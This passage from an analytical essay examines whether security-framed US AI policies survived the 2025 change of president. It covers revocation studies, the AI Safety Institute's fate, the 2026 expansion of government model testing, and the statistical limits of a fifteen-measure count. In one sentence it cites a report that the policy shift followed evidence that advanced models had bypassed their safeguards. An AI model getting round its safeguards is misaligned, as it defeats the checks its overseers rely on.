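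Lowande and Poznansky also estimate whether foreign policy orders were safer than others, which is the closest available test of Shaw's observation. In their main model, a foreign policy order had about 12% lower odds of revocation in the next term, but this difference could be due to chance (a coefficient of −0.125, with a standard error of 0.095). When they left out Franklin Roosevelt's orders, the reduction grew to about 23% and was statistically significant (−0.258, with a standard error of 0.108). If an order started with an 11% chance of revocation, 23% lower odds would reduce that to about 9%. If a security rationale has a similar effect, the effect is real but far too small to detect in fifteen cases.

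The same researchers found that Thrower's results on divided government could change direction depending on the other variables in the model. Disagreement between the president who issued an order and a later one was a more reliable predictor of revocation. They also found that presidents were less likely to revoke orders with effects that are hard to undo, such as moving property or setting up a new working centre. The research computing pilot, though not an executive order, resembles this group because hundreds of projects already depended on it. Executive Order 14110 mostly told agencies to write rules and reports, which a successor can reverse more easily.

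However, revoking a document does not always change policy. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, but Lowande and Poznansky point out that most had already outlived their purpose. The opposite happened with AI in 2025 and 2026, when several documents disappeared but the policies in them continued.

### Did security language save government testing?

The AI Safety Institute is the best evidence that a security rationale predicted survival. It was created to work on safety, but by the end of 2024 it also had a role in NSM-25 and a task force on national security risks. In early 2025, when its staff faced dismissal and the vice president was mocking talk of safety, companies could defend it by pointing to the "significant national security implications" of AI, a phrase WilmerHale quotes from their comments. Lutnick then kept the parts of its work that dealt with weapons and cyberattacks.

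On this view, the security language preserved an office with trained testers and working relationships with developers. When Mythos alarmed officials in April 2026, they could build on that office, and within weeks it had signed agreements with three more companies. Goldman notes that officials presented the renewed testing as a response to immediate security risks and said less about ethics or existential danger. A tally based on each measure's original rationale would miss this effect because it would count the institute as a safety measure.

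The defence plausibly explains why testing continued, but it relies partly on arguments that companies made after Trump took office, so it cannot show that the original rationale predicted survival. Security language also did not reliably protect measures. Lutnick accused Biden's officials of using national security as a cover for censorship, and the Diffusion Rule did not survive despite its strong security case.

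The language probably did not cause the 2026 expansion either. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes the administration's change of mind to Mythos, to evidence that advanced models had bypassed their safeguards, and to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told the New York Times in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos, that the political mood was shifting mostly because models were becoming more capable. Even if the administration had closed its testing office in 2025, it would probably still have wanted to examine a model that could break into banks.

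Trump also gave the main role in the new system to the NSA and the Treasury rather than to the surviving office. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, complained that the administration had done "no preparatory work" and had not hired the experts it needed. His criticism overlooks the more than 40 evaluations the institute had completed, but the improvised restrictions of June 2026 support his broader point. Security language probably influenced which kinds of testing continued, but the new models' abilities explain much better why testing grew.

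### Limits of the count

Fifteen cases cannot show a modest effect. Suppose that all six security measures had survived, along with the six others that did. Even if survival had nothing to do with rationale, the chance that twelve survivors picked at random from fifteen measures would include all six security measures is:

C(12,6) ÷ C(15,6) = 924 ÷ 5,005 ≈ 18%

Here C(12,6) is the number of ways to choose six items from twelve. Even a perfect record for the security measures would therefore have been weak evidence, so a tie does not rule out a real advantage for them. The fifteen measures are also the best-known ones, not a random sample.

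The outcomes are also linked, so the effective number of cases is smaller than fifteen. The Commerce Department was responsible for seven of the measures. In November 2026 a single BIS rule both repealed most of the Diffusion Rule and tightened the chip controls. One shift in attitude at the White House, or one official's departure, could affect several measures at once.

All the evidence comes from one unusual change of president. Trump was returning to office after four years, so he inherited some policies that his own first-term officials had begun, and he had campaigned against Biden personally. A successor who had never held the office might have judged measures more by their purpose than Trump did, and less by their origin.
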